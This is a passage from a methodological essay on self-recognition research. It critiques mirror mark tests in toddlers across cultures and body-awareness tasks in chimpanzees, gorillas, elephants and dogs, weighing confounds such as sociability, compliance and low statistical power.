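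The same children also took a delayed version of the mark test at age 4. An experimenter secretly put a large sticker on the child's forehead during a game, and two minutes later the child watched a video of this happening. A child who understood that the video showed her own recent past should reach up for the sticker. This test is meant to measure a sense of oneself as lasting through time. It correlated at .26 with the mirror test from two years earlier, which was not significant, and at .22 with verbal IQ. Its correlation with the other self-awareness test was thus barely higher than its correlation with a test of general knowledge and verbal reasoning, the same pattern that discredited Thorndike's social intelligence test.

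An object control also casts doubt on the delayed-video test. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues describe an earlier study in which young children had similar trouble using a video to learn about a surprising object in the room. If a child can't connect a recording with the present even when it shows an object, her failure to find the sticker on her own head is weak evidence about her sense of self.

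In *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) asked whether the mirror test predicts performance on a very different kind of task, a memory test. An experimenter showed Danish infants of about 18 months some unfamiliar objects and put each one either in the infant's own box or in a box belonging to a puppet called Sven. The infants then saw each object on a screen beside a slightly altered copy, while an eye-tracker recorded which one they looked at. The 34 infants who had passed the mirror test tended to remember their own objects better than Sven's, while the 37 who had failed it remembered only Sven's.

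General ability does not easily explain this reversal. If the infants who passed the mirror test were simply more advanced, they should have remembered more objects of both kinds, and there was no sign that they did. But the effect is not large, and the infants who recognized themselves did not reliably remember even their own objects above chance. A second experiment, with 82 older toddlers, also found better memory for the child's own objects, but it deliberately included only children whose parents said they recognized themselves, so it could not retest the link with mirror self-recognition.

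Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found no difference in inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a habitual response), which they used as a stand-in for general cognitive maturity. They reported no age difference either, though that evidence was inconclusive. Inhibitory control is a reasonable check, but it is a narrow substitute for mental age and does not measure vocabulary.

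Parents in the study reported whether their child used her own name or words such as "me" and "mine". The researchers tested whether this verbal self-reference predicted memory for the objects and found no evidence that it did. For pronouns, the data were about equally likely with or without the predicted interaction, so they can't support a claim that passing the mark test predicts memory but using pronouns doesn't. The analysis also didn't control for language when comparing infants who passed the mark test with those who failed.

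Brownell and colleagues took their pronoun scores from the MacArthur inventory, a long checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands or says, but they used only the eight pronouns. A total vocabulary score from the same form could have served as the missing control. A child who says "me" early probably says "dog" and "shoe" early too, so the total score could have shown whether performance on the mark test is related to words for the self in particular.

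## Toddlers who see the mark and do not touch it

A child can know that the face in the mirror is hers and still fail the mark test. To pass, she also has to notice the mark, know that it wasn't there before, want to do something about it, feel free to do it in front of adults, and guide her hand to a place she can't see directly. If any of these is missing, the researcher records a failure, just as for a child who thinks her reflection is another toddler.

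Some experimenters have disrupted one step of the mark test to see whether passing depends on it. In *Mirror Self-Recognition beyond the Face*, Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006) examined the role of what children expect to see. They secretly put stickers on toddlers' legs, where the stickers were visible only in a mirror, and the toddlers touched them about as often as stickers on their faces. When the researchers disguised the legs before marking them, toddlers did not touch the stickers unless they had first had 30 seconds to look at their disguised legs. So a child can fail because her idea of her own appearance is out of date, though she can apparently update it quickly.

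Practice at reaching for one's own face may matter too. *First recognition of self in the mirror is spurred by touch* (Robards-Forbes, 2024) describes an experiment at the University of Texas at Austin in which babies prompted to touch their faces recognized themselves earlier than other babies. The researchers think touch helps bring about self-recognition. But touching the face is also how a child passes the mark test, so the practice might have improved the babies' aim without changing what they understood about the mirror.

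The most obvious reason toddlers might recognize themselves and still fail the test is that they aren't motivated to touch the mark, which is also a worry with animals. Toddlers often have food on their faces and don't seem to mind.

### A doll with a dirty face

Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere (1996), in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, tried to find the children whom the usual test misses. They tested children in Munich aged 18.2 to 18.9 months, so age can hardly explain differences among them.

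The first 45 children took the classic test. Each played with an experimenter in front of a mirror until the child had looked at their own face at least three times. Then, while wiping the child's nose, the parent put a large dot of rouge below the right eye. Back at the mirror, the experimenter asked, "Who is that?" Children who tried to touch the dot counted as recognizers, even if they reached for the matching spot on the left side of the face.

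Asendorpf and colleagues divided the children who did not qualify as recognizers into two groups. They called a case ambiguous if the child stood still and watched the reflection for at least five seconds without reaching for the dot, or touched their mouth or nose instead. They classed the rest as nonrecognizers.

The other 59 children took a revised test. Before anyone marked them, the experimenter showed them a big doll with rouge under its eye, explained that the doll needed cleaning, and offered a tissue. After at least another minute of play, the parent marked the child. At the mirror, the experimenter said, "Oh, look, there is a mark!", repeating it if necessary, but never pointed at the child or the reflection. If the child still didn't touch the dot, the experimenter held out a tissue and asked for help cleaning "the face", without saying whose. Children who then reached for the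 dot while watching themselves in the mirror counted as delayed recognizers.

| Result | Classic test (42 children) | Revised test (56 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the mark before any request to clean | 45% | 45% |
| Touched it only after the request | No request made | 16% |
| All recognizers | 45% | 61% |
| Ambiguous | 26% | 11% |
| Nonrecognizers | 29% | 29% |

The share of nonrecognizers was the same in both groups, so the extra recognizers seem to have come from children who would otherwise have been ambiguous. The classic test apparently leaves many children ambiguous. Asendorpf and colleagues re-examined videotapes from an earlier study in which 113 slightly older children had taken that test. Of the 54 who had not passed, they classified 25 as ambiguous, or 22% of all the children in the study.

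The difference between the two tests was not statistically significant (p = .11). With groups this small, the observed 16-point rise in recognizers is compatible with a true change anywhere from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 35. The experimenter also tested all the children in the classic group first, so she had much more practice at getting toddlers to react to a mirror when she started the revised version.

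However, the group comparison isn't the only evidence that the test misses some children who recognize themselves. Nine children in the revised test ignored the mark until the experimenter asked for help, and then touched it. Each child's behavior can be compared before and after the request, so the order of the tests and the p-value matter little here. Some of the nine might just have needed longer at the mirror, which a control group that waited as long without a request could have tested. The main question is whether the nine really recognized themselves.

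Asendorpf and colleagues argue that the children understood the reflection, because they wiped their own faces. If they had merely been repeating what they did with the doll, they should have wiped the mirror, which was the easiest response for a child who didn't understand it.

This is a good argument against one kind of false positive, but there is another. Parents wipe toddlers' faces several times a day, so a toddler who gets a tissue and hears "clean the face" may wipe her own out of habit. The scoring partly guards against this, since a child had to be watching the mirror and a wipe across the mouth or nose didn't count. Making the same request to children with no rouge on their faces would have been a better safeguard. If they rarely rubbed the spot below the eye, habit could not explain the nine.

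The doll's contribution is also unclear. Asendorpf and colleagues suggest that cleaning it helped the children understand that a mark on their own face should come off. But children who had seen the doll and heard the experimenter announce a mark were no more likely to touch it unasked than children in the classic test, and the whole gain came after the tissue and the request.

### Sociable children

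Asendorpf and colleagues then compared the mark test with a very different task. They theorized that to recognize herself, a child must connect the image she sees with her idea of herself. This requires what they call secondary representation, the ability to think about situations other than the one in front of her. Taking another person's point of view also requires it, so self-recognition and perspective-taking should develop together.

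The task was synchronic imitation, in which two people do the same thing with the same kind of toy while watching each other. It is one of the main ways toddlers communicate before they can talk much. The experimenter rattled a toy sandmill or hummed a lullaby to a doll, offered the child a similar toy, and continued for 30 seconds, changing the action halfway through.

With the ambiguous cases excluded, 69% of the 51 recognizers and 52% of the 27 nonrecognizers copied her at least once, but the difference was not reliable. However, 17 recognizers and only one nonrecognizer kept copying her for more than ten seconds, which corresponds to a correlation of about .33 between passing the mark test and sustained imitation.

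In another phase the experimenter copied the child for up to five minutes. Just over half of each group (57% of recognizers and 56% of nonrecognizers) tested her by switching rapidly between actions and watching what she did. Together with the figures for copying at least once, this works as a discriminant check. Most nonrecognizers could imitate an adult and notice when an adult was imitating them, so they probably didn't lack either skill, but they rarely continued the imitation game.

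A reviewer proposed a simpler explanation, that the recognizers may just have been more sociable, and Asendorpf and colleagues admit they could not rule it out. A sociable child will want to keep playing with the experimenter, while a less sociable one may prefer to examine the sandmill. The sociable child may also do better at the mirror, either because she looks at faces in mirrors more and so learns sooner that one of them is hers, or because she behaves less indifferently in front of the mirror, so the researchers are less likely to misclassify her.

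If sociable children recognize themselves earlier, the mark test is measuring self-recognition, as intended, and sociability partly explains why children differ. If they only react more visibly, the test is partly measuring sociability. In both cases the mark test and the imitation task would correlate, even though neither ability depends on the other.

Sociability would have to correlate at about .58 with both tasks to account for a correlation of .33 by itself, since .58 × .58 is about .33. That would be a very strong correlation for a personality trait in 18-month-olds. Sociability could easily explain part of the agreement, though. If it correlated at .40 with each task, a partial correlation of about .20 would remain.

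The phase in which the experimenter copied the child also counts slightly against sociability. A sociable child ought to be more interested in an adult who copies her, yet the two groups were equally likely to test the experimenter. (The recognizers did vary their actions more when they tested her, so the evidence isn't all on one side.)

On the other hand, the revised mirror test may have made the problem worse. In both the revised test and the imitation task, a friendly adult invites the child to join in with what she is doing, so an obliging child would do well at both. This is method variance in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Asendorpf and colleagues report that delayed recognizers imitated for as long as immediate ones, and take this as support for the revised test. But a child who wiped her face only because an adult asked her to might also be a keen imitator. There were only nine delayed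 recognizers, and they varied so much that their average isn't reliably different from the nonrecognizers' either.

Asendorpf and Baudonnière found a much stronger association in an earlier study. They paired toddlers who did not know each other and saw sustained imitation in 10 of the 12 pairs of recognizers and 1 of the 9 pairs of nonrecognizers. However, pairing toddlers from the same group magnifies any difference between the groups, including a difference in sociability, because both toddlers must be willing to take part in the imitation.

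The theory of secondary representation holds that a third factor underlies both self-recognition and imitation, so it predicts the same correlation between them as sociability does. To separate the two explanations, Asendorpf and colleagues suggest measuring secondary representation when nobody else is involved, for example by seeing whether a child playing alone pretends to use an object that isn't there. If this measure predicted both self-recognition and imitation, sociability would be a poor explanation for the correlation.

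### Children who freeze

Motivation and sociability matter much more in comparisons between countries. Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, gave a simplified mark test to 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and 6 years old. The children did not try to touch or remove the mark, even though many were years past the age at which Western toddlers pass. The researchers then tested 133 children aged 3 to 4½ in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru, along with children in the United States and Canada. Most of the North American children reached for the mark, but far fewer of the others did.

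Many of the Kenyan children froze in front of the mirror. Broesch and colleagues doubted that these children had failed to recognize themselves and suggested that they froze out of compliance. In a community that expects children to follow adults' lead, a child who finds something odd on her face while an unfamiliar adult is watching may wait to find out what she is supposed to do. That seems plausible, especially for the older children, because it is hard to believe that a 5-year-old has no concept of herself.

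This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and it needs a separate measure of compliance. *Self-recognition and self-regulation* (Seidl-de-Moura, Bandeira and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2004 study by Heidi Keller and others that included one. Mothers in Greece, Costa Rica and rural Cameroon asked their toddlers to fetch objects and put them away. An experimenter also left each child alone with the mother and a transparent box of tempting food, with instructions not to open it for two minutes. Greek toddlers did best on the mirror test, followed by the Costa Ricans and then the Cameroonians. The order was reversed on the compliance tasks, much as the order of the Zambian and Scottish infants reversed between the mirror and cart tests.

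This fits the idea that compliant children hold back at the mirror. But there are only three data points, and the three places differ in many other ways, including how often toddlers get to look in a mirror.

Comparisons within a country point in the opposite direction. Seidl-de-Moura and colleagues gave the mark test and a set of simple requests to 94 Brazilian toddlers aged 17 to 22 months, and girls did better than boys on both. Asendorpf and colleagues also found that girls recognized themselves more often, by 78% to 54% once they had left out the ambiguous cases. If compliance held toddlers back at the mirror, the more compliant sex should have done worse. (The rouge itself may be to blame for some of this. Seidl-de-Moura and colleagues note that some researchers use stickers, partly because girls may be more familiar with lipstick.)

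One way to reconcile these results is to distinguish a child's willingness to do what an adult asks from her hesitation to act until an adult asks. A child could easily show both, but only the hesitation would stop her from touching the mark. The compliance tasks mostly measure how well children follow instructions.

The revised Munich test would be a more direct way to check whether the Kenyan children were waiting for permission. In that test, an adult holds out a tissue and asks for help cleaning "the face". If the children were waiting for permission, this request would give it, and many more of them should pass. In Munich, 9 of the 31 children who had not yet touched the mark passed after the request. A much larger proportion in Kenya would be strong evidence for Broesch and colleagues' explanation, provided that unmarked children didn't wipe the same spot.

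### Three checks in Vanuatu

In a doctoral thesis supervised by Broesch, Cebioglu (2019) compared infants aged 18 to 22 months in urban Canada and in rural Vanuatu, an island country in the South Pacific. In Canada 68% of the infants passed the mark test, compared with 7% in Vanuatu. Cebioglu checked three explanations unrelated to self-awareness (too little motivation to touch the mark, not understanding mirrors, and immature representational thinking) and concluded that none accounted for the low rate in Vanuatu.

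Such checks can rule out more when the gap is larger, and here it is very large. If infants in the two places are equally likely to recognize themselves, about nine in ten of the ni-Vanuatu infants who recognized themselves must have failed the test for some other reason. Any single rival explanation would have to apply to nearly all of them. Even a rough check should detect a factor that common, though it could easily miss one that affected one infant in five.

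The check on motivation tests whether infants want to act on a mark at all, usually by putting one where the child can see it without a mirror. If infants promptly remove a sticker from their own arm, indifference to stickers can't explain why they leave one on their face. This only partly answers Broesch and colleagues, because a child who freezes at an unfamiliar mirror, with adults watching for her reaction, might still readily remove a sticker from her arm. None of Cebioglu's three checks directly tests for compliance, though the one on motivation comes closest.

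The check on understanding mirrors tests whether infants know that a reflection corresponds to something real. A child who sees a toy in the mirror and turns around to get it has grasped this. If ni-Vanuatu infants understand it as well as Canadian infants do, their failures don't come from general confusion about reflections. They might still be unfamiliar with their own faces, and so not realize that the mark is new. This seems less likely because the toddlers in Nielsen and colleagues' study needed only 30 seconds to get used to their disguised legs, although those toddlers had presumably spent more time around mirrors.

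Representational thinking is close to what Asendorpf and colleagues call secondary representation. Their theory holds that self-recognition requires it, so controlling for it risks removing part of what the test is meant to measure. But Cebioglu found that representational thinking didn't explain the gap. If so, infants can be capable of it and still fail the mark test, and they must develop or learn something else to pass. This is compatible with the theory, which treats secondary representation as necessary but not sufficient, though it makes the theory less useful for explaining who passes.

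Cebioglu suggests that the missing factor is social. Of several aspects of mother-infant interaction, the best predictor of passing was how much the mother imitated her infant during toy play. But the sample combined two countries with pass rates of 7% and 68%, so anything that differed between the countries would tend to predict passing. Cebioglu therefore repeated the analysis with infants aged 15 to 21 months from a culturally diverse Canadian city. Mothers' imitation still predicted passing, even with the infants' temperament held constant. Temperament is usually taken to include sociability, so this is some evidence that the link between imitation and self-recognition isn't explained only by some children being more outgoing, though the finding concerns imitation by the mother and not by the child.

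A later study suggests that ni-Vanuatu children pass the same test at an older age. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a rural farming community. Of these, 29% passed, the youngest at 24 months. The pass rate rose with age, and most children passed by the end of their third year. Cebioglu had tested infants no older than 22 months, so the 7% seems much less surprising.

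Later development of self-recognition in Vanuatu explains this kind of delay more easily than reluctance to touch the mark does, although children may also grow bolder with age. Later development cannot explain the Kenyan results, because those children included 5-year-olds. The low pass rates may therefore be due more to later development in Vanuatu and more to reluctance in Kenya.

Petrović and colleagues also looked for convergent evidence. Children who passed the mark test tended to do well on a control test with a mark on the leg, and were more likely to show embarrassment or groom themselves at the mirror. The leg test is weak evidence of convergence, because a child who doesn't care about marks will fail both tests. Embarrassment and grooming are better evidence because they don't depend on an interest in marks. But all these behaviors could increase with age between 17 and 36 months,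 which alone would make them correlate. The children who groomed themselves at the mirror but left the mark alone would be worth counting separately, because they are the most likely to have recognized themselves and still failed the mark test.

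## Apes, elephants and dogs tested on their own bodies

Few animals have taken both a mirror test and a body-as-obstacle task. According to Vanhooland and colleagues, only studies of children had previously compared how the same individuals did on both. Vanhooland's team tested 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a zoo in the Netherlands.

Chimpanzees are the standard example of an animal that recognizes itself in a mirror, while only three gorillas have shown evidence of it. Both are large apes, and Daniel Povinelli and John Cant proposed in 1995 that heavy apes needed an explicit idea of their own bodies to move safely through trees, whereas light monkeys could rely on stereotyped movements. If the same idea of the body makes self-recognition possible, an ape that does well on the mirror task should also understand when its body is in the way. Vanhooland and colleagues therefore expected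 chimpanzees that did better on the mirror task to do better on the body task too. They expected gorillas to fail the mirror task, perhaps because the species had lost the ability, but to pass the body task.

### Handheld mirrors and a box with a lid

For four weeks the researchers left small plastic ovals in each enclosure, one per ape, for five days at a time. The ovals were mirrors in the second and third weeks and transparent pieces of the same size and shape in the first and last, so that the researchers could separate reactions to a reflection from reactions to a new toy.

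Vanhooland and colleagues counted how often unmarked apes touched, scratched or groomed themselves near an oval mirror or a transparent oval, and whether they were looking at the object at the time. Gorillas touched themselves in these ways 23 times near a mirror and 16 times near a transparent oval, so the mirror count alone is weak evidence of self-recognition. Chimpanzees did so 41 times near a mirror and once near a transparent oval. The ape was looking at the object during 27 of these 81 actions, all of them with mirrors. Two chimpanzees, Erika and Tushi, accounted for 22 and 4 of the 27. The last came from a gorilla and was so brief that the researchers did not count it as self-recognition.

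Erika had a small abscess on her nose, and she used the mirror to inspect it and watch herself try to drain it. Other apes might also have recognized themselves but found nothing to inspect. A lack of interest in the objects is unlikely to explain the gorillas' failure, since as a group they handled them for about nine times as long as the chimpanzees did. They also held the mirrors up to their eyes, so gaze aversion is an unlikely explanation too.

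For the body task, the researchers built a wooden box 50 cm across with a food dispenser inside. An ape had to lift a lid on top and hold it open to reach the food, and the experimenter released more only after the lid had closed. The box was first on the ground, then hung from ropes, then mounted on a pole. When it was on the pole, an ape had to climb onto the box to reach the lid, then move off the lid to lift it. Unlike the toddlers with the cart, the apes needed no instructions, so their scores could not depend on understanding a request.

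A control box had holes in the top and side instead of a lid, so an ape could sit on it and eat. When the boxes hung from ropes, the apes spent less time on top of the one with the lid than the one with holes, although the ropes made a less stable seat. This suggests they were keeping their bodies out of the way. There was no reliable difference on the pole.

In the pole condition, chimpanzees succeeded in about 98% of their attempts to open the lid, and gorillas in about 97%. Vanhooland and colleagues concede that the apes may have learned some of this from using the box earlier, on the ground and on the ropes, or from watching one another. An ape standing on the lid could also feel the lid push against its feet, and might step off for that reason alone.

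The scoring also mixed two kinds of failure. An ape failed if it tried to lift the lid while standing on it or while another ape was sitting on it. Only the first involves the ape's own body. Scored separately, the second could have served as a rough equivalent of the heavy object that Moore and colleagues put on the toddlers' mat.

### Why the two scores could hardly have correlated

Vanhooland and colleagues correlated the number of self-directed actions at the mirror with success at opening the box on the pole. The correlation was .123 (p = .594) with 19 degrees of freedom, so the calculation included 21 of the 26 apes.

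The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The value of $z$ is .124, and its standard error is 1/√(21 − 3), or .236. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −.338 to .586, and converting these limits back to correlations gives a 95% interval of about −.33 to .53. That range includes both the zero correlation that Ross and colleagues found in toddlers and the moderate one that Moore and colleagues found. If the true correlation were .30, a study of 21 apes would have only about a 25% chance of reaching statistical significance. An 80% chance would require about 85 apes.

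Even this interval overstates the study's precision. The formula assumes that both scores are roughly normally distributed, but nearly every ape scored zero at the mirror and close to 100% on the box. Vanhooland and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they could have led to an underestimate.

Only Erika, Tushi and the one gorilla scored above zero at the mirror, so the correlation depends almost entirely on how those three did on the box. A rough calculation assumes that all three were among the 21 and never made a mistake. The chimpanzees averaged 98.3% on the pole, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a perfect score is less than half a standard deviation above average. If the whole sample had that average and spread, the correlation would be about .13. With the gorillas' average and spread, it would be lower still. The observed .123 may therefore be close to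 the highest value that these scores could have produced.

So the study provides almost no evidence on whether the two abilities are related in apes. A harder box would help, as Vanhooland and colleagues suggest. Testing younger chimpanzees would also help, because the ones in this group were 16 to 61 years old. In earlier research, about 80% of chimpanzees aged 8 to 16 showed signs of self-recognition, compared with about 35% of older ones.

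The researchers also did not measure general ability. The control box doesn't provide a measure of it, because they used the box to see where the apes sat, not to score them on a comparable problem that didn't involve their own bodies.

The comparison between species is more informative than the correlation. Gorillas did as well as chimpanzees on the box, although none of the gorillas convincingly recognized itself. Vanhooland and colleagues raise two possible explanations. The box may be better at detecting self-awareness, because it offers food and poses a problem that apes might meet in the wild, or it may not require self-awareness at all.

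A body image is what an individual knows about its own body and can reflect on, while a body schema is the unconscious record that lets it move around without bumping into things. Hermit crabs pick shells that fit them and budgerigars adjust their flight to the width of a gap, and a body schema might be enough for either. If it is also enough to pass the box test, we would expect a high pass rate, but some of the animals that passed would be unable to take themselves as objects of attention. A high pass rate alone therefore can't show whether the test is sensitive or lenient.

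### Elephants and dogs on the mat

In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik adapted the toddlers' cart test for 12 Asian elephants in Thailand. An elephant walked onto a rubber mat, picked up a stick tied to the mat, and tried to pass it to an experimenter in front. Lenkei and colleagues later based their dog experiment on this one.

Both teams ran a condition in which the object was loose, to see whether the animals left the mat out of habit. Both also had a person tug the mat, to check whether the animals left because they disliked the movement under their feet. Only the team testing dogs added a control with the object fixed to the ground.

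| Condition | Elephants: average share of trials in which they left the mat | Dogs: number that left the mat on the first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Object tied to the mat | 88% | 27 of 32 |
| Object loose | 7% | 5 of 49 |
| Person tugs the mat | 25% | 5 of 49 |
| Object fixed to the ground | Not run | 14 of 32 |

The elephants do not seem to have needed long practice. In the first session of 12 trials, they left the mat 9.5 times on average when the stick was tied to it and 2.25 times when the stick was loose. Six of the 12 elephants succeeded on their first trial. Dale and Plotnik also compared the first session with a chance level of 50%, but the loose-stick trials are a better baseline because there is no particular reason to expect an elephant without body awareness to step off a mat half the time.

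However, a loose stick offers no resistance. An elephant that stepped off the mat whenever an object resisted its pull, perhaps to get a better position for pulling, would behave just as these elephants did. Dale and Plotnik say they could not rule this out. They would have liked to replace the elephant on the mat with a heavy weight, as Moore and colleagues did with toddlers, but could not find anything heavy enough for a suitable comparison.

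The tugging control is also weaker than it looks, because a person can't pull as hard as an elephant. Dale and Plotnik reply that elephants' feet are so sensitive that any tug would bother them if tugging were the problem. Some of the elephants may well have been bothered. The reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 17 trials out of 48, so a few elephants must have left the tugged mat often while others hardly ever did. The difference between conditions held across the group, but discomfort remains a reasonable explanation for those few elephants.

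In the dog test, Lenkei and colleagues controlled for resistance by fixing the object to the ground, a condition they call "crucially important". In that condition, 14 of the 32 dogs still left the mat, which shows how often a frustrated dog will walk off. The extra 13 dogs that left when the object was tied to the mat are the evidence for body awareness.

Lenkei and colleagues noticed that the tether itself could affect when a dog left the mat. A toy fixed to the ground moved only about 5 cm, so a dog that refused to let go of it could not easily step off the mat with its front feet. A toy tied to the mat imposed no such limit. The researchers therefore also measured how soon each dog stepped off with its hind feet, which the tether did not restrict. Across all four trials, dogs did this sooner when the toy was tied to the mat, but the difference was not significant on the first trial alone,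 before they could have learned from earlier trials. With 32 dogs, the study could easily have missed a real difference on the first trial, but the claim that the dogs understood the problem from the start rests on the measures that the tether could distort.

The researchers also excluded five dogs that left the mat when someone tugged it. This was sensible, since those dogs might have left for the wrong reason in the main test, but it means the results describe only dogs that stayed calm on a moving mat.

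These controls show that animals tend to leave the mat when leaving helps and to stay when it doesn't. Unlike the heavy object used with toddlers, they don't test whether the dogs that did best on the mat are simply good at solving problems.

The mirror results for these species also come from different animals than the body-test results. An Asian elephant passed the mark test in a 2006 study, though an earlier study had found no self-recognition in the species. Dogs have failed mirror tests. Lenkei and colleagues regard their result with dogs as the first indication that an animal can recognize its body as an obstacle but not recognize itself visually, and the gorillas now look like a second case. This argument assumes that the mirror failures are genuine, but Lenkei and colleagues suspect that vision is the wrong sense to use when testing dogs.

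### Dogs at doorways

If dogs know something about their own bodies, they should know roughly how big they are. *That dog won't fit* (Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues, 2019) tested this using a wooden panel placed across a room, with a single adjustable opening. The researchers set the opening according to each dog's measurements. Someone on the far side then called the dog, and the researchers timed how long it took to reach the opening.

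In one experiment, 32 dogs faced openings that were either comfortably large or much too small, and then an intermediate one that they could still get through. They took the least time to reach the large opening, longer to reach the intermediate one, and the longest to reach the small one. In another experiment, the researchers made the opening smaller on each trial until the dog did not go through, and then enlarged it by one step. Of 42 dogs, 19 did not try the smallest opening, but only 6 did not try the slightly larger one.

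Lenkei and colleagues offered one opening at a time so that dogs could not pick the larger of two. They rejected loss of interest as the reason the dogs had slowed down, because the dogs in the first experiment did not slow down over repeated trials with the large opening.

Learning is harder to rule out. Before the dogs in the first experiment saw the intermediate opening, they had spent ten or more trials finding out that large openings led to food and small ones didn't. Lenkei and colleagues take as support the similarity between their results and those of the cognitive bias test, in which animals learn that one signal brings a reward and another doesn't, and then respond at an intermediate speed to a signal halfway between. But animals can show that pattern with signals that have nothing to do with their bodies, so the similarity seems to be at least as much evidence for ordinary learning.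 The experiment with the shrinking opening is less open to this objection, since dogs met almost every size only once.

A third experiment compared long-legged dogs with short-legged breeds such as dachshunds. The dogs first went through a tall, narrow opening three times, and then faced the same opening turned on its side. Both kinds of dog slowed down. Lenkei and colleagues argue that this is evidence against the dogs being guided by past experience with doorways, because a low opening is still fairly comfortable for a dachshund and so only the long-legged dogs should have slowed. The result is also evidence against the dogs knowing their own height, since a dachshund that did should not have minded the low opening. Lenkei and colleagues suggest that surprise at the change may have slowed the dogs.

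*Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle*, a later paper in the same line of research, acknowledges another limitation. When there was only one opening, dogs approached it whether or not it was big enough, but animals outside the laboratory often have several routes to choose from.

Starić, Arnauer and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, made a stronger version of this criticism, arguing that if there is only one way to reach the owner, a dog's speed may mostly show how much it wants to get there. They gave dogs a choice of two openings in a fence, with food on the far side and the owner sitting blindfolded on the dog's side. They also compared 25 dogs that had trained and competed in agility, a sport in which dogs race over jumps and through tunnels, with 24 that had no such training. If dogs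 learn their own size through practice, the agility dogs should have chosen better.

Agility dogs and untrained dogs both walked through the larger opening more often when they could fit through either, and both mostly avoided trying an opening that was too small. Training affected other measures. Agility dogs generally got to the food faster once they had approached the fence. They also preferred wide, low openings to tall, narrow ones, while untrained dogs had no clear preference. Starić and colleagues think this is because agility courses have many obstacles to duck under or run through and hardly any tall, narrow gaps.

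In a second experiment, dogs chose between openings covered by a plastic plant, paper or wood. Here the untrained dogs did better. The plant took less force to push through than the paper, and when offered those two, the untrained dogs chose the plant an estimated 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the agility dogs. The agility dogs may have understood the materials but hesitated because their training had taught them not to knock things over.

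Researchers who score such tests by how fast a dog gets through an opening are partly measuring training, since a fast dog may have practiced more without knowing its body any better. Training seems to affect the choice of opening less, although a comparison of two groups of about 25 dogs could easily miss a modest difference. The owners had also decided which dogs to train, so the groups may have differed in breed or temperament before training.

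In the choice test, whenever the two openings had the same shape, the correct answer was the larger one. A dog that always headed for the larger opening would have scored perfectly on those trials without knowing its own size. Comparing the openings with each other seems to be enough to judge which is more convenient, although Starić and colleagues argue that a dog needs to know its own size to do so.

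One detail does suggest that fit mattered. Dogs usually tried the medium opening before the small one, which they could not get through, but they were no more likely to try the large opening first than the medium one, both of which they could get through. However, the three sizes were in a ratio of 3:2:1, so the large and medium openings would also have been harder to tell apart than the medium and small ones. A cleaner test would give the same pair of openings to dogs of different sizes. If fit matters, a terrier that fits through both should treat them as equally good, while a Labrador that fits through only one should strongly prefer it.

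### Self-awareness and general ability in chimpanzees

Researchers who want to compare apes' self-awareness with their other abilities can measure those abilities with the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Pope, Russell and Hopkins (2015) used a version with 12 tasks in *The association between imitation recognition and socio-communicative competencies in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. Eight tasks concern the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or choosing the larger of two amounts. The other four are social, such as following a person's gaze or showing a person where food is.

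Pope and colleagues compared 49 chimpanzees' scores on the battery with how they reacted to being imitated. In some three-minute trials, an experimenter copied whatever the chimpanzee did. In control trials, she responded with different actions, followed a routine of her own, or did nothing. The researchers looked for signs that the chimpanzee was testing her, the most elaborate of which was a "testing sequence" of at least four different actions in a row while watching her. One chimpanzee pulled on the mesh of the enclosure, hit it with a hand and then a foot, did a handstand, kicked the mesh, spun around and kicked it again. Chimpanzees behaved this way more often when the experimenter was copying them than in any control condition.

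Pope and colleagues then divided the chimpanzees into 25 who had produced testing sequences in at least two of three sessions and 24 who had not. The consistent testers did better on the social tasks but not on the physical ones. They tested the difference between these two comparisons directly and found it significant (p = .009). If testing sequences only reflected general cleverness, the consistent testers should have done better on the physical tasks too. Two other signs, repeating an action and holding an odd pose, showed no such difference between the overall social and physical scores.

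Sociability could explain the result, as it could in the Munich toddlers. The social tasks on which consistent testers did better all involved communicating with a person. A chimpanzee that enjoys dealing with people might do well at those tasks and also enjoy being copied. Method variance could also have played a part, because the same two experimenters gave both sets of tests and a chimpanzee that liked them could have scored higher on both.

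Noticing that someone is copying you also differs from recognizing yourself. Pope and colleagues suggest that the two are related, since a mirror copies movements more precisely than any imitator and chimpanzees new to mirrors often make repetitive movements in front of them, but they say the link needs further investigation. A finding in toddlers gives some reason to doubt it. Asendorpf and colleagues, whose definition of a testing sequence Pope and colleagues adapted, found that toddlers who recognized themselves were no more likely to test an adult who was imitating them than toddlers who did not recognize themselves.

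It therefore seems to be an open question whether chimpanzees who recognize themselves in mirrors also do better on the battery. Answering it might not take much new work. William Hopkins, one of the paper's authors, has co-written several studies of mirror self-recognition in chimpanzees, so some animals may already have scores on both the battery and the mirror test. If those who recognized themselves did better on the physical tasks as well as the social ones, general ability would become a serious rival explanation for passing the mirror test.

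Other research on animal cognition often lacks such checks too. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a 2020 review, found that researchers rarely validate the cognitive tests they give to animals. In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, Christoph Völter and colleagues similarly complain that researchers usually measure an ability with a single task and then readily treat a difference in scores between species as a difference in the ability.

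In their own battery, the researchers checked whether tasks meant to measure the same ability did so. They gave 55 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 185 Scottish preschoolers three tasks for each of three abilities: holding back an impulse, keeping something in memory despite distraction, and shifting attention. In all three impulse tasks, the subject had to ignore food that was visible but out of reach behind transparent plastic and search an opaque container instead. The tasks differed mainly in their equipment, which was a pair of boxes, a set of cylinders or a grid of doors. Even so, in both species, a factor shared by each ability's three tasks described the data no better than treating the tasks as separate.

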